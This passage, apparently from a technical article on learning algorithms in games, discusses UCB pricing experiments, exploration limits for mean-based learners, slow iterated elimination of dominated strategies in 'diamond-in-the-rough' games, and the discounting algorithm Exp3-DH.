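In their own experiments, Bichler and colleagues found high prices with UCB, another rule that doesn't plan ahead. It chooses the price with the highest estimated payoff after adding a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. They compared four algorithms that receive only their own profits as feedback, in five two-seller markets with 21 prices each. Each experiment lasted 250,000 periods and was run ten times. Prices stayed well above equilibrium only when both sellers used UCB, and even then the results varied widely between runs. Pairs of different algorithms ended up close to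 equilibrium, and UCB's effect was much weaker with more than three sellers.

A likely reason is that identical UCB sellers try the same prices at the same time. Each sees what happens when both charge a high price but rarely what happens when it undercuts the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, this can prevent even a single round of elimination. Douglas and colleagues (2024), whose work Bichler and colleagues discuss, argue that deterministic rules such as UCB always learn to cooperate in this game, while rules that sometimes experiment at random never do. Two identical deterministic learners always make the same choice, so in Sgroi's version they would see two years in prison after silence and four after informing, but never the one year that a lone informer serves.

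### Learning only from one's own payoffs

Players who see only the payoffs of their own choices must keep trying strategies that seem bad, in case those strategies have improved. Durmann and Kleber (2026) show in *Mean-based algorithms* that this exploration limits how quickly the bound *γ*(*t*) of a mean-based learner can shrink.

Suppose that strategy 1 has had a payoff of 1/2 per period and strategy 2 a payoff of 0, and that strategy 1's total lead has just passed *γt*. The learner must now choose strategy 2 with probability at most *γ*. If strategy 2's payoff then rises to 1, it gains 1/2 per period on strategy 1. It needs about 4*γt* periods to close the gap and build a lead of *γt*, at which point the learner must prefer it. During that time the learner tries strategy 2 only about 4*γ*²*t* times on average. If this number is well below 1, the learner will probably not notice the change,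 so *γ* must be at least about 1/(2√*t*).

The exploration rate that Durmann and Kleber suggest for their two algorithms shrinks more slowly, roughly like the fourth root of (ln *t*)/*t*. After a million periods, a learner still chooses at random about 6% of the time. Players who can see what every strategy would have earned do not face this limit.

### A diamond in the rough

Full information does not make later elimination rounds fast, however. Wu and colleagues study what they call diamond-in-the-rough games, in which both players choose a number from 1 to *K*. A player receives their own number unless it is too high, in which case they lose *c*. The row player may exceed the column player's number by at most 1, and the column player may not exceed the row player's at all. With *K* = 3, the payoffs before rescaling are:

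| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 1 | 1, −*c* | 1, −*c* |
| **2** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, −*c* |
| **3** | −*c*, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

Row 2 dominates row 1, then column 2 dominates column 1, row 3 dominates row 2, and column 3 dominates column 2. In general, elimination takes 2*K* − 2 rounds and leaves (*K*, *K*), the best outcome for both players.

The lower bound applies to a family of algorithms called dual averaging, which add up past payoffs and turn the totals into probabilities. The family includes multiplicative weights, with fictitious play as a limiting case. Wu and colleagues prove that if *c* is at least 3*K*² and newer observations never count more than older ones, both players choose numbers below *K* at least half the time for the first 3^(*K* − 2) periods. With 20 numbers, that is about 387 million periods. The bound holds even if the players know exactly what every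 strategy would have earned.

The delay comes from the players' long memory. While the column player often chooses low numbers, the row player's high numbers build up large losses. When the column player moves up, one of those high numbers becomes worthwhile, but its total still includes all the old losses. These losses are roughly proportional to the time already played, so the time needed to recover from them is too. The column player then faces the same problem. Each step multiplies the elapsed time by at least 1 + 2*c*/(3*K*²), which is 3 when *c* = 3*K*².

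Very low swap regret does not rule out such delays. Suppose *K* = *c* = 10 and the players choose (5, 5) in 89% of periods, (5, 4) in 10%, (4, 4) in 1%, and so on down to (1, 1), with each profile ten times rarer than the one before it. At (5, 5), the row player would gain 1 by switching to 6, but the switch would cost 15 whenever the column player chose 4. The same kind of risk deters every other upward move except the row player's switch from 1 to 2, and (1, 1) occurs only once in 100 million periods. After scaling payoffs to at most 1, no player could gain more than a billionth per period by replacing one strategy with another. Yet the players never choose (10, 10), and they earn only about half what they would there.

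Players whose swap regret falls to zero must eventually reach the solution, but this can take a very long time. The fastest no-swap-regret algorithm that Wu and colleagues cite would need about 10¹³ periods to guarantee a swap regret of one billionth. In their simulations, players using such algorithms were still choosing the first few numbers after 100 million periods.

### Forgetting old payoffs

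Wu and colleagues avoid the exponential delay by gradually discounting old observations. Their algorithm, Exp3-DH, scores every strategy and usually favours those with high scores, but sometimes explores at random. After period *t*, it multiplies every score by [*t*/(*t* + 1)]^*β*. It then divides the latest payoff by the probability of choosing the strategy that earned it, and adds the result to that strategy's score. The division keeps rarely chosen strategies from being at a disadvantage.

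A payoff from period *s* then has a weight of (*s*/*t*)^*β* in period *t*. With *β* = 0, all observations count equally. With *β* = 38, an observation from nine-tenths of the way through the record has about 2% of the weight of a new one, and anything from the first half has almost no weight.

The threshold argument shows why this helps. Under these weights, the periods before *T* make up about (*T*/*t*)^(1 + *β*) of the total weight after *t* periods. A strategy that stopped being worthwhile at time *T* therefore loses its appeal by about

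*t* = *T*(1 + *M*/*g*)^(1/(1 + *β*)),

instead of *T*(1 + *M*/*g*). If 1 + *M*/*g* is 3 and elimination takes 40 rounds, equal weighting can multiply the time by up to 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹. With *β* = 40, the factors for all 40 rounds multiply to less than 3.

Exp3-DH's effective memory grows with the length of the record, so it keeps enough recent observations to average out the noise. A player who remembered only the latest payoff would react faster, but noise would make the choices unreliable. Wu and colleagues prove that if all players use Exp3-DH with a suitable *β*, the probability of choosing any iteratively dominated strategy becomes small within a number of periods polynomial in the number of players, the number of strategies and the inverse of the smallest payoff margin. Players who do not know how many rounds elimination takes can set *β* to the total number of strategies in the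 game.

Wu and colleagues tested six algorithms on a diamond-in-the-rough game with 20 numbers, which takes 38 rounds of elimination to solve. The players learned from noisy payoffs for 100 million periods. Exp3-DH got much further than the other five algorithms, none of which got beyond five or six rounds. One of those five counts the latest observation twice, so a slight preference for recent experience is not enough to solve the game.

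They found a similar advantage in a version of Akerlof's market for used cars. In Akerlof's model, a buyer who cannot judge quality offers no more than the average value of the cars on sale. The owners of the best cars then withdraw, which lowers the average and drives out the next best, until only the worst are left. With 50 or 200 sellers, the market collapsed much sooner when everyone used Exp3-DH than when they used the other algorithms.
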